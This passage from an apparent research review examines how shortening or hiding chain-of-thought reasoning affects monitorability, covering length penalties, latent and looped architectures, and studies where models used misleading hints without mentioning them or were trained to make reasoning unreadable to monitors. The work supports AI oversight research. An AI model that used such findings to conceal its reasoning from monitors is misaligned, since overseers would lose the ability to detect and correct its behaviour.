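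Irving's objection applies to ordinary transformers as well as looped ones, since many already have around 100 layers. If a limit of that size guarantees nothing, limited depth alone never guaranteed that today's models would reason in readable text. But in practice, models get much less out of their layers than an ideal circuit would. Even on grade-school word problems, GPT-4o did far better when it wrote out its reasoning. Limited depth evidently pushes models to write out their reasoning, although nobody can prove how much.

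That makes opaque serial depth more useful for comparing designs than for declaring one safe. A change from 9,300 to 93,000 is a good reason to investigate, whether or not 9,300 was safe. Redwood Research, where Sheffield and colleagues did their work, also suggests testing what models can do without written reasoning. Such tests address the concern more directly, but they can't be run until the model exists, and a model may fail them without using its full ability.

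### Why models may keep writing

Hidden steps may be able to do more with fewer iterations, but Astral Codex Ten argues that developers currently can't train a model to loop through them until it has solved a whole problem. It argues that the approach would work if they could. Models learn from human writing, which contains countless examples of people working through problems in words, but there is no comparable collection of useful hidden states to imitate. A model trained to reason in text therefore starts with a method that already works, while a latent reasoner has to learn what to put in its hidden states and how to use them.

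Recurrence across tokens also slows training. When an ordinary transformer trains on a document, the hardware can process all the tokens together, as it does with a prompt. If each position needed the final hidden state of the one before, the hardware would have to process the tokens in order. The training program would also have to trace the effect of an early hidden state through thousands of later passes, which takes a lot of memory and can make the training signal fade or become unstable.

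Some recurrent designs avoid most of the slowdown because their updates are simple enough to calculate in parallel. But circuit depth is roughly the time a computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware, so a model that can process a long document quickly in parallel can't also do a long sequence of dependent hidden steps across it. Sheffield and colleagues accordingly find that Mamba, one such design, has only moderately more opaque depth than a comparable transformer. The full-bandwidth transformer, which carries hidden states from token to token alongside the text, allows much more.

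The loss of parallel training matters less in reinforcement learning, where the model already writes its attempts one token at a time. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that recurrence becomes more practical as developers devote a larger share of their computation to it. Looped transformers avoid much of the problem even in earlier training, because they repeat layers within each token and can still process different tokens in parallel.

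Written reasoning also helps with reinforcement learning, because a model chooses its tokens partly at random and so reasons differently each time it attempts a question. R1-Zero learned by comparing its attempts, which required them to differ. If a model did all its reasoning in deterministic hidden steps, the reasoning would be the same in every attempt at a question, and only the written answer could vary. The developer would need another source of variety, such as noise in the hidden states.

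Even a model that trains well with loops has to divide a fixed budget between computation per token and the number of tokens. Suppose a 100-layer model has enough computation for a million layer runs, ignoring the cost of reading its context:

| Passes through the layers per token | Tokens it can write | Layer runs between tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 2 | 5,000 | 200 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
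| 1,000 | 10 | 100,000 |

Every row of the table has the same total number of layer runs, but in the lower rows more of the computation is hidden. More computation per token can make each token better, but it leaves the model fewer tokens in which to record results, try another approach or correct a mistake. The best balance depends on the problem and on how well the model uses its extra passes. Halving the number of tokens and looping twice for each one roughly halves how much earlier reasoning the model rereads, which favours using fewer tokens.

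Sebastian Raschka points out that a model that uses more recurrent passes may need fewer reasoning tokens, but so may a larger ordinary model. The larger model also gains weights in which to store knowledge, whereas looping only lets a model do more computation with the knowledge it already has. An AI-written literature summary in the post on Astra describes a long-standing finding that extra weights help more than extra loops for the same amount of computation, but the summary cites no direct test of more loops at the scale of leading models.

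One practical advantage of loops is that the developer may be able to change their number after training, which isn't possible with ordinary layers. The post describes a looped model that rarely used 64 loops in training but could use them effectively afterwards. However, researchers working with another design found that performance became unpredictable with more loops than were used in training.

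## Experiments that shorten written reasoning

Developers can make reasoning cheaper while keeping an ordinary transformer by training it to write less, using the same reinforcement learning that taught it to reason. Researchers have shown on small open models that this can remove half the text or more with little loss of accuracy. The effect on monitoring is less settled and seems to depend a good deal on the method.

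### How a length penalty changes the reward

The most direct method is to add a length penalty to the reward. Kimi Team, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, published the rule that the Chinese company Moonshot AI used for one of its early reasoning models. The model makes several attempts at each question, and the training program compares their lengths:

> λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest length) / (longest length − shortest length)

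A correct attempt receives λ on top of its reward for being correct. A wrong attempt receives λ only when λ is negative, so the model can't earn a bonus for a quick wrong answer.

Suppose the model makes three correct attempts, of 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 tokens. The lengths span 4,000 tokens, so the 2,000-token attempt is a quarter of the way up the range and gets 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25. In the table, a correct answer earns 1 point and λ counts at full weight, but in practice the developer chooses the weight.

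| Length | λ | Total reward | Compared with the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.5 | 1.5 | +0.42 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.25 | 1.25 | +0.17 |
| 5,000 tokens | −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.58 |

With the penalty, training makes the short attempt more likely and the long one less likely, even on questions the model has already mastered. Without the penalty, all three attempts would score 1, and the model would learn nothing from comparing them.

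The rule also affects questions the model gets wrong. Three wrong attempts of the same lengths would receive 0, 0 and −0.5, which discourages the longest attempt. If only the 5,000-token attempt were correct, it would score 0.5 and the others 0. Its advantage would be half what it would be without the penalty, and doubling the penalty's weight would eliminate it. This could do harm on problems such as complex proofs, where correct attempts tend to be long. Kimi's developers found that the penalty could slow early training, so they left it out at first and added it later.

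The rule has no built-in stopping point because it compares attempts with each other. Correct attempts of 100, 200 and 500 tokens would receive the same three bonuses as attempts ten times as long. Each extra token lowers the bonus by 1/4,000 of a point in the original group and by 1/400 in the shorter one, so the pressure to cut each token increases as the attempts get shorter. The pressure eases only when the shorter attempts start to fail.

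A length penalty should remove text that the model writes out of habit before text that it needs. In the original group, the penalty for a 40-token sentence is 0.01 points, so the sentence is worth writing only if it raises the chance of a correct answer by roughly one percentage point. An intermediate calculation may well do that, but a remark such as "the user seems to want C, so I'll go with that" probably won't, because the model can follow the user's wishes without writing them down.

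### Targets, caps and shorter examples

Another way to shorten the chain is to give the model a target length in the prompt, as in L1, one of the methods compared in *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One version of L1 trains the model to hit the target, and another trains it to stay below it. Suppose the first version's reward is 1 point for a correct answer, minus 0.0003 for each token above or below the target. With a target of 2,000 tokens, correct answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens would both score 0.7. This reward doesn't encourage the model to shorten its reasoning past the target, and a developer can ask for longer chains when the stakes are high.

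A hard budget stops the model at a token limit. An attempt that hasn't reached an answer by then counts as wrong, however good the reasoning was. Length below the limit isn't penalized, so a model with a 4,000-token budget gains nothing by cutting a remark from a 3,000-token chain. On harder questions, where the reasoning can run past the limit, the pressure to shorten it starts abruptly. Kimi's developers combined a lower limit with the length penalty in a separate round of training meant to shorten the model's answers. Even a developer that isn't trying to save tokens has some limit, because the reasoning has to fit into the longest context the model can handle.

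A developer can also train the model on shorter examples. One of Kimi's methods was to generate several answers to a question, keep the shortest correct one and train the model to imitate it. The model wrote these examples itself, so they should read much like its other reasoning. Methods that delete individual tokens from a chain can leave terse text with connecting words missing. In either case, the model learns to leave out whatever the examples leave out, which can include remarks about its motives.

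### How much text models can lose

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) reports training open models with fewer than 10 billion weights to give responses 1.8 to 4.2 times shorter, with essentially no loss of accuracy. The smallest, a Qwen model with 0.6 billion weights, scored 40.7% with an average of 5,890 tokens before training and 42.3% with 2,023 tokens after.

Earlier methods did worse on the same small model. Two of them preserved its accuracy but shortened its answers by a factor of only 1.3 to 1.4. Others shortened the answers much more, but with a loss of accuracy that the paper calls catastrophic. So a developer can make answers much shorter without losing accuracy, but not by cutting text indiscriminately.

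*IAPO* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports reasoning up to 47% shorter with better accuracy. The method estimates how much each token reveals about the final answer beyond what the preceding text reveals, and rewards the informative tokens. This is a sensible way to find padding, but it could fail to keep what a safety monitor needs. For example, a sentence in which the model identifies its situation as a test may reveal a lot about its intentions but nothing about the final answer.

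Models can lose this much text partly because they often keep writing after they have settled on an answer. Across nine open models and seven sets of problems, *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) found that the most common mismatch between the written reasoning and the model's internal state was continued reasoning after the answer had formed. The researchers used the model's hidden states to estimate when the answer formed, so the timing is approximate. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (Wang and Reid, 2026) likewise argues that written reasoning helps because of its content and that extra length by itself does little.

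Agents can also save tokens by taking fewer turns. *Doing More with Less Tokens* (2026) points out that existing training methods overlook the unproductive turns in long programming tasks, and it trains coding agents to avoid them. An agent that stops repeating a failed search saves all the tokens each repeat would have used. A monitor probably loses less information from the missing repeats than from a terser explanation of why the agent deleted a file.

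Accuracy on mathematics and science questions can hide other damage. Zeng and colleagues tested whether shortened models still refused harmful requests and answered harmless ones, using a set of 400 prompts called HarmBench. These are their results for Qwen3-8B:

| Method | Average length on this test | Correct refusals and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 682 tokens | 68.8% |
| L1, hitting a target length | 553 tokens | 58.8% |
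| L1, staying below a maximum | 505 tokens | 58.0% |
| Prompt to "be concise" | 880 tokens | 63.0% |
| Removing tokens from the chain | 500 tokens | 65.3% |
| Training on preferred shorter answers | 648 tokens | 65.0% |

The prompt to be concise made responses longer on this test, although it shortened them on others. Removing tokens produced the shortest responses and lost 3.5 percentage points, while L1 lost about 10, so length alone can't explain the losses. Zeng and colleagues suggest, without testing either explanation, that further training may overwrite some of what the model learned about refusing, or that shorter reasoning may leave it less room to consider whether a request is harmful.

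For the last row of the table, they tried to avoid the problem by training the model on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer was both shorter and better. On reasoning tests, this shortened the chain by 19.3% and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 94.8% on grade-school problems compared with 94.5% before. With another 8-billion-weight model, the same training cut the average response on HarmBench from 1,378 tokens to 376 and raised the score from 71.5% to 82.2%. A single automated judge assessed the responses to harmful prompts, so differences of a few points may not mean much. But developers evidently have some control over whether shortening the reasoning also reduces accuracy or safety.

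### What shorter chains leave out

Refusal tests measure a model's behavior. To test whether a reader can still tell why the model behaved as it did, researchers often add a misleading hint to the prompt, such as a note that a professor chose answer D. If the model switches to D, the hint probably influenced it, so researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint.

Models with full-length chains often mention hints in their reasoning. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which 12 open models chose the answer that a misleading hint pointed to. Words related to the hint appeared in the reasoning 88% of the time but in the final answer only 33% of the time. Keyword searches are crude, since words like "pattern" or "source" can appear for other reasons. Still, in more than half the cases, those words appeared only in the chain, so a monitor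 that read just the answer would have missed them.

A July 2026 paper on the frontier between compression and monitorability found that shortening written reasoning can remove mentions of misleading hints that still steer the answers. It tested Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B, two open models with about 4 billion and 14 billion weights. Their compressed chains mentioned the hints 7 to 35 percentage points less often. For the larger model, the monitor's detection rate fell from 69% to 49%. A developer who checked only the answers would not notice this drop, because the hints influenced them as much as before.

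Some of that loss could come from having less text to read. To separate this from the effect of the training, the paper used a control that deleted random sentences from chains until they were as short as the compressed ones. Suppose random deletion cuts a chain from 50 sentences to 20. If one sentence mentions the hint, it has a 40% chance of surviving. If three sentences mention it, the chance that at least one survives is 79%. If compressed chains keep a mention less often than random deletion does, the training is removing it selectively.

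If shortness alone is responsible, any cut of the same size will do similar damage. Selective omission would depend on the method, so a developer might avoid it by shortening the reasoning another way. The length penalty gives some reason to expect selective omission, because the model can save tokens by following a hint without mentioning it.

*Reasoning Under Pressure*, a November 2025 paper by MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, reports a more reassuring result. They trained a reasoning model with several different incentives and tested whether a monitor could predict an important hidden variable from the model's reasoning. After they controlled for accuracy, neither length penalties nor a common penalty for drifting from the starting model had a consistent effect on the monitor's performance. Penalizing the model whenever the monitor succeeded made the monitor perform worse.

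The control for accuracy may explain part of the disagreement. If a harsh penalty makes a model worse at its task, monitoring can suffer because the model no longer does the reasoning that the monitor is meant to detect. The results probably also depend on what the monitor has to detect, because a penalty can't easily remove a step the model needs to answer correctly, whereas mentioning a hint is optional. Finding no consistent effect in one set of tasks is therefore compatible with a large effect on whether models mention hints.

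The Alignment Forum post *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes a similar split across the wider research on training incentives. In some experiments, models learn to obscure their reasoning, and in others it stays readable despite heavy pressure. The post proposes a framework for predicting which rewards will lead models to obscure their reasoning. A length penalty is difficult to classify because it penalizes every token equally, while its effect on monitoring depends on which tokens the model can do without.

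### What happens when models write more

The strongest evidence that longer chains help monitors comes from *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues), the full paper behind OpenAI's December 2025 announcement. The paper scores a monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it catches by the share of innocent cases it leaves alone. A monitor that catches 80% of real cases and clears 90% of innocent ones scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25.

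Sensitivity scores need an adjustment when the test uses hints, because a model might have chosen the hinted answer anyway. In one of the paper's examples, a model picks the hinted answer 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint therefore accounts for at least 60 of those 85 percentage points, or 71% of the times the model picks that answer. Nobody can tell which individual choices the hint caused, so the monitor gets the maximum sensitivity score if it flags at least 71% of the times the hinted model picks that answer.

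When the researchers allowed the same models to reason at greater length, monitorability tended to rise with the length of the chain. It was generally quite low for short chains. In the training runs for o3 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, changes in monitorability largely tracked the number of reasoning tokens. Monitorability rose early and then stayed roughly level, apart from a noticeable drop midway through the Codex run. On two sets of multiple-choice questions, o3 became harder to monitor during training, and the researchers think this was probably because it began writing less on them.

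Two training runs are a small sample, and length may not have caused all of these changes. Another experiment in the paper shows more clearly how brevity and concealment can go together. The researchers rewarded a model about the size of o4-mini for writing reasoning that would make its later actions hard to predict. Its chains became drastically shorter, and this accounted for most of the loss of monitorability.

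Monitorability kept falling after the length levelled off. Some chains consisted of a single filler word, such as "Weasel". Early in the run, each remaining token had become more informative on average, even though the monitor could learn less from the chain as a whole. Information per token is a poor test of whether compression has preserved readability, because a denser chain can still leave out what the monitor needs to know.

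This experiment suggests that if a new model writes, say, half as much as its predecessor, the developer should test the monitor again, even if the remaining text looks ordinary. It doesn't show that ordinary length penalties lead to "Weasel", because a developer that adds one isn't asking for concealment.

### Why longer chains sometimes reveal less

Anthropic's 2025 study of misleading hints, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that unfaithful chains of thought, which failed to mention a hint the model had used, were longer on average than faithful ones. This is evidence against the idea that models leave hints out to save space.

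Hard questions tend to produce long chains of reasoning and may also be harder to monitor. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that monitorability fell as logic puzzles grew larger and was lower on graduate-level science questions than on easier ones. They suggest that a model may depend on a hint without explaining itself when it can't reliably work out the answer.

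The following made-up figures show how this can reverse the apparent effect of length:

| Question | With a short chain | With a long chain |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1,000 tokens, monitor catches 60% | 2,000 tokens, monitor catches 70% |
| Hard | 5,000 tokens, monitor catches 30% | 10,000 tokens, monitor catches 40% |

More reasoning helps the monitor on either question, although a single chart of all four results would show detection falling as chains got longer. Anthropic compared chains the model happened to write, while Guan and colleagues changed how much reasoning each model did. The second kind of comparison is a better guide to what happens when a developer shortens the reasoning, though difficulty may not fully explain Anthropic's finding.

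*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation helped another model predict the first model's behaviour. Explanations with longer reasoning behind them were slightly less helpful, but the paper warns that question difficulty could explain this. In a better comparison, which varied reasoning effort directly, more effort made explanations slightly more helpful for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but there was no relationship for GPT-5.2.

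Difficulty can't explain another result from Xiong and colleagues, because they trained the same model on the same mathematics problems and changed only the maximum length allowed in training. They scored monitoring as Guan and colleagues did:

| Limit in training | Mathematics | Programming | Science | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.36 |
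| 6,144 tokens | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| 8,192 tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The model trained with the longest reasoning limit was slightly better at the tasks and harder to monitor. Xiong and colleagues suspect that the extra room led to rambling or repetitive reasoning. They used a small model, with 1.5 billion weights, and one set of training data, so the size of the effect may differ in leading models. The direction is plausible, though, because a limit that stops a model from rambling leaves the useful text in place and gives the monitor less to read.

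Guan and colleagues changed how long models that were already trained reasoned, whereas Xiong and colleagues changed the reasoning habits a model learned in training, so they can both be right. A model trained to reason concisely might be easier to monitor than one trained to ramble, and either might become harder to monitor if a customer turned down its reasoning effort.

Length may also affect only some of the properties that monitors look for. Young found no meaningful link between the length of a chain and whether the answer omitted a hint that the chain had mentioned. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found no simple relationship between length and how well a model's expressed confidence matched other estimates of how sure it was. Neither result contradicts the finding that compression removes hints, because whether a monitor can catch a hint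 in the chain is a different question.

Comparing effect sizes across studies is also risky. Young cites his own companion work, in which the choice of classifier alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points, nearly as much as the largest fall in hint mentions that the compression paper reported. A before-and-after comparison using the same monitor is more trustworthy than comparing percentages from two papers.

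Given these experiments, it is risky to judge a shorter chain by its length. Removing repetition after the answer has formed probably does little harm to monitoring and may even help it. Monitoring is at risk when training removes remarks that explain the model's choice but don't improve its score. Both kinds of cut look like an efficiency gain, so a developer can't tell from token counts and accuracy which has happened.

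### Paying for easier monitoring

OpenAI reported that a small model that thinks for longer can be easier to monitor than a large one that thinks briefly. The company trained a family of models with a roughly hundredfold range of pretraining compute, the computation used in the first stage of learning from text. It then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same science, mathematics and programming tasks, and ran each one at many levels of effort so that it could compare large and small models at the same level of performance.

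A larger model does more computation per token, so it can do more of its reasoning in hidden states, while a smaller model has to write more of its reasoning out. The monitorability tax that Guan and colleagues describe includes both extra computation and slightly lower capability. If the smaller model needed a tenth as much computation per token but wrote 20 times as many tokens, its answer would take twice as much computation. The answer would also take longer unless the smaller model wrote tokens at least 20 times as fast.

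One medium-sized model departed noticeably from the pattern, possibly by chance. Smaller models can also be worse at using their written reasoning, so shrinking the model won't always help. The comparison used familiar kinds of problems, and a small model that matches a large one on competition programming might fall behind on unfamiliar work, which would make the tax higher.

For a given level of performance, the cheaper option is often the one that produces less reasoning to read, so cost pressure discourages developers from paying the tax. A company may accept the cheaper option for a customer-service chatbot but refuse it for an agent with access to its own training code. OpenAI expects that developers may have to pay the tax as they put more capable models into higher-stakes settings, but choosing a slower, more expensive system would take some discipline when customers can't see the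 difference.

Asking follow-up questions may be cheaper. After the model answers, the developer keeps the original reasoning in the context and asks something like "Did you do something sketchy?" The model reasons again before replying, and the monitor reads this new reasoning as well. In OpenAI's tests, this made monitoring easier on average, especially when the original reasoning was short. Repeating the question helped further. Reading only the model's reply to the question helped less, which suggests that models reveal more in their reasoning than in their answers.

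OpenAI calls these results preliminary and tried only a few types of question. A deceptive model might also learn to reason more carefully when it expected questions. But the method could let a developer keep short chains for routine use and generate more text only when a response looks suspicious, as long as the model can still state what it left out the first time.

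## Experiments that move reasoning into hidden states

A compressed chain of thought still leaves text for a monitor to read. Researchers have also tried to move some or all of the reasoning into hidden states. Some designs replace the written steps with hidden ones, others run a model's layers several times before each token, and others keep the text but pass a hidden state along with every token. The designs differ in what they save and how much reasoning they hide. Nearly all public tests use models far smaller than the leading ones.

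### Replacing the written steps

Most work on replacing written reasoning with hidden states builds on Coconut, a method Hao and colleagues introduced in December 2024. Coconut feeds the model's last hidden state, which researchers call a continuous thought, back in as the next input. A marker after the question starts this process, and after a set number of steps another marker returns the model to text for the answer.

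The model has to learn what to put in its continuous thoughts. Hao and colleagues taught it gradually, replacing the first written step with continuous thoughts, then the first two, and so on. CODI, a later method, trains one model to solve each problem both with written reasoning and with continuous thoughts. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* explains that the training compares the model's internal states just before the answer in the two versions and makes them more similar, so the continuous thoughts have to bring the model to roughly the same state as the written reasoning would. SIM-CoT, which builds on CODI, adds a decoder that tries to reconstruct each written step from the matching thought, so the model gets feedback on every thought.

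The same paper compared these methods using Llama 3.2 1B, an open model with about a billion weights. For mathematics, the training data was a set of 385,000 grade-school problems that GPT-4 had generated. These are the shares of test questions the models answered correctly:

| Type of reasoning | Grade-school mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.5% | 68.3% |
| Written | 61.9% | 62.9% |
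| CODI | 55.5% | 66.4% |
| SIM-CoT | 56.1% | 64.4% |

In mathematics, continuous thoughts kept more than four-fifths of the improvement from written reasoning. The model answered common-sense questions best with no reasoning at all, so there the continuous thoughts replaced text that hadn't helped.

The written reasoning in this comparison was already very short. Asked how long John needs to write three 400-page books at 20 pages a day, the model wrote only "3\*400=1200" and "1200/20=60" before its answer. The continuous thoughts replaced a couple of equations, which are far shorter than a 10,000-token chain. A developer that wants cheaper reasoning could use terse text like this, which is still readable, so hidden states have to improve on terse text as well as on full paragraphs.

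Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, report a larger saving. Their method, FLaRe, first trains an encoder to compress a written solution into a code made of eight lists of 512 numbers. The reasoning model then learns to produce this code from the question alone. It starts with random noise, refines all eight lists together over 20 steps, and then writes the answer. Finally, the model tries new questions and trains on the codes that led to correct answers, much as other reasoning models learn from their successful attempts.

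On arithmetic problems, again with a model of about a billion weights, FLaRe reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in a quarter of the time. Terse text can do nearly as well. When Xu and colleagues asked GPT-4o to keep its steps short, it kept about 95% of its accuracy on grade-school problems and took about a quarter of the time. The models and baselines differ too much for a close comparison, but the case for giving up readable text is weak for problems at this level of difficulty.

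FLaRe also shows that a hidden state's large capacity isn't much use by itself. When Ouali and colleagues enlarged the code from eight lists to 32, the decoder's accuracy in reproducing written solutions rose from 96.8% to 99.4%, but the model's accuracy on test questions fell from 47.1% to 25.4%. The model has to generate the whole code from the question, and a more detailed code gives it more to get right.

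A decoder can turn FLaRe's codes back into written solutions, but a monitor that reads them may see clearer reasoning than the model used. In the version with eight lists, the decoded solutions reached the right answer 53.2% of the time, while the model's own answers from the same codes were right 47.1% of the time. Ouali and colleagues explain that the decoder can turn a rough code into a well-formed solution.

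### Running the layers more than once

A looped transformer still writes ordinary text, including a chain of thought if the developer trains it to.

Geiping and colleagues published one of the best-known examples, Huginn, in 2025. As Raschka describes it, two layers process the input, four layers run repeatedly, and two more produce the output. In each round, the repeated layers receive their own previous result and the output of the first two layers, so they keep access to the original input. The number of rounds varied at random during training, so the user can choose 8, 32 or 64 rounds afterwards. Huginn has 3.5 billion parameters and was trained on 800 billion tokens.

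ByteDance's Ouro repeats its whole stack of layers four times. *Closing the Loop* (2026) came within 3.7 points of the smaller Ouro model on a word-prediction test with 5.2 times less pretraining data, which suggests that Ouro was trained on several trillion tokens. In *Loop the Loopies!*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead repeat each layer before moving to the next. With three layers and two loops, the order is 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, where Ouro's method would give 1, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3. *SMELT* (2026), from ByteDance, Tsinghua University and elsewhere, repeats only the middle half of the layers.

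| Largest model | Weights | Stored layers | Layer runs per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, with 32 loops | 3.5 billion | 8 | 132 |
| Ouro | 2.6 billion | 48 | 192 |
| Loopie | 20 billion | 27 | 54 |
| SMELT | 54 billion | 30 | 45 |

The Loopie and SMELT models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. The largest Loopie model stores 20 billion weights but uses about 2 billion for each token.

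### What looping saves

A 12-layer model that runs its layers twice per token stores half as many layer weights as an ordinary 24-layer model. However, *SMELT* notes that it does about the same computation per token and needs just as large a KV cache. The hidden states differ on the second pass, so the model stores separate keys and values for each pass. Raschka reports that the developers of Nanbeige, another looped model, tried sharing one cache between the two passes, which halved the cache but made the model worse.

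Looping therefore saves storage for weights, but it adds computation to every token compared with running the same 12 layers once. It also doesn't necessarily speed up generation, because the chip generally has to read the repeated layers' weights again on each pass.

Looping reduces the number of layers a model has to store, but the model still has to run every layer on each loop. Compared with an unlooped model of the same depth, looping a whole stack twice halves the number of stored layers, and looping it four times cuts the number by 75%. Huginn, with 32 loops, stores 94% fewer. Some press coverage claims that looped models need 50 to 90% less computing power. These papers don't support that claim, though the range resembles the reduction in stored layers.

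*SMELT* makes the fairest comparison of computation, because it gives looped and ordinary models nearly the same computation per token, total weights and KV cache. The looped model uses shorter hidden states to offset the computation of its extra layer runs. In one small example, a 12-layer model makes 18 layer runs, and its hidden states have 1,056 numbers instead of 1,280. This also makes every expert smaller, so the model has 288 experts per layer instead of 192 to replace the lost weights.

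With everything matched, the looped models reached the same prediction error with 6.8 to 10.0% less training computation at one budget and 14.7 to 18.0% less at a budget ten times larger. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 8% to 28% for the 18% figure. The models were trained on at most about 215 billion tokens. Training efficiency also doesn't show whether a looped model would write shorter chains of thought.

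Loopie's gain comes partly from using the hardware better. Gao and colleagues compared it with an ordinary model of 30 billion weights that took about the same time to train, although Loopie does about 1.42 times as much nominal computation per token. Loopie stores fewer layers, which frees enough memory during training to double the amount of text each chip processes at once, so the chips run more efficiently.

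In that comparison, Loopie trailed for roughly the first 600 billion tokens and led for the rest of the 800-billion-token run. The final models trained for longer. The paper gives two figures for their main stage, 2.28 trillion and 3 trillion tokens, and says another 1.26 trillion tokens of higher-quality data followed. The memory saving that offset the extra computation occurs in training, so a provider serving the model would probably still have to pay for that computation on every token it sells.

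*UpLoop* (2026) trains a shallow model first, which takes less computation, and uses the computation saved to run loops later in training. Its looped models improved on ordinary ones at three sizes without more training computation, but the finished models do more computation per token.

### How much each extra loop adds

More loops usually help if the number of stored weights stays fixed, but the benefit depends on the task. Raschka reports that Huginn's score on a common-sense test mostly levelled off after about eight loops, whereas its grade-school mathematics and programming scores gained from additional loops. He also describes experiments in which reusing layers improved multi-step mathematics but barely changed how much information a model could memorize.

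The returns look poorer once the comparison includes cost. *SMELT* cites an estimate by Schwethelm and colleagues that running a block of layers r times is worth about r^0.46 separate blocks. This gives the following values:

| Loops | Cost, in block runs | Worth, in separate blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.4 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.9 |
| 32 | 32 | 4.9 |

Running one block four times takes as much computation as running four separate blocks, but is estimated to help less than two separate blocks would. The estimate comes from models without mixtures of experts, in which looped layers performed worse than ordinary layers at equal computation. Mixtures of experts offer a way around this because they can store more weights without using many more of them per token.

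Two loops seem to work best. In a small *SMELT* experiment, the prediction error was 1.9445 without looping, 1.9257 with two loops, 1.9385 with three and 1.9360 with four. The budget was fixed, so each extra loop required a narrower model. The researchers trained each version only once, so the difference between three and four means little, but both were clearly worse than two. Gao and colleagues also found the largest marginal benefit at two loops, and Nanbeige's developers decided that a third wasn't worth adding.

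A developer that loops layers only to save training computation has little reason to add much opaque serial depth, which matters for monitoring. *SMELT* runs 50% more layers than its baseline. Loopie runs 54 layers to its baseline's 48, or one eighth more. Both remain close to ordinary transformers, as long as their loops don't share a cache.

A developer comparing the price of whole answers might choose eight or 32 loops if the extra loops let a model write much less. Replacing thousands of reasoning tokens would save far more than a few extra loops cost. Gao and colleagues base their preference for two loops on pretraining budgets, and they note that larger numbers may be useful where computation at the time of use is cheap.

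### Keeping the text and adding a hidden channel

An ordinary model discards its final hidden state once it has picked a token. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, keep that state and combine it with the token to form the next input:

> next input = (A × hidden state) ⊙ sigmoid(B × token)

A and B are grids of numbers that the model learns. The sigmoid function maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The token therefore sets gates that control how much of the hidden state gets through. If A turns the hidden state into (2, −4, 1) and the token sets the gates to (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), the next input is (1.8, −2, 0.1).

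The model still writes a normal chain of thought, but each step also starts with the result of the whole previous pass, including anything the token didn't express. This removes the bottleneck described earlier.

Using the hidden channel adds very little computation. In the tested model, A and B together contain about 4.7 million numbers, compared with about a billion weights in total. Wang and colleagues put the added computation at less than 1% per generated token, and the channel doesn't enlarge the KV cache. A looped transformer, by contrast, has to run its layers again.

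Training is harder, because recurrence across tokens normally rules out processing a document in parallel. Wang and colleagues get round this with several passes over the whole document:

1. The first pass is ordinary. The model processes all the tokens in parallel and produces a final hidden state for each.
2. The training program shifts these states one place to the right, so that each token meets the state of the token before it. It combines the two and runs the model again, still in parallel.
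3. A third pass does the same with the states from the second.

An 8,192-token document therefore needs two or three sequential passes instead of 8,192. However, the model is trained to pass information only along short hidden paths. With three passes, a state can influence the inputs of only the next two tokens.

Extra passes take a lot of compute, so the first 75% of training uses just one. One schedule then uses two passes for the next 22% and three for the last 3%, an average of 1.28. With the three-pass stage, the error stayed flat through 30 rounds of feedback, whereas the model trained without it became unstable when the feedback continued for longer than in training.

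The models had a billion weights and were trained on up to 400 billion tokens. This table shows results for the version that averaged 1.5 passes, after further training to follow instructions. That version read each prompt twice before answering. The programming scores count a problem as solved if any of three attempts succeeds.

| Test | Ordinary, 400 billion tokens | Full-bandwidth, 400 billion tokens | Ordinary, 1 trillion tokens |
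|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 68.4% | 73.1% | 70.1% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 46.4% | 48.8% | 47.4% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 44.9% | 48.8% | 50.0% |
| MBPP (programming) | 40.3% | 42.3% | 41.9% |

Wang and colleagues' overall claim, more cautious than the best of these results, is that their models match or approach ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. The extra passes also raise training computation by a factor of 1.28 to 1.5, so the design mainly saves data rather than computation. Its commercial appeal is a better model at nearly the same cost per generated token.

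Before instruction training, and without examples in the prompt, the model also often wrote shorter reasoning with the hidden channel on than with it off. The effect was weaker after instruction training or with worked examples in the prompt. Wang and colleagues suspect that imitating fully written solutions taught the model to write everything out again. Training it on its own solutions might preserve the shorter style, but they haven't tested this. Raschka adds that the study didn't check whether an ordinary model with more layers would write less too.

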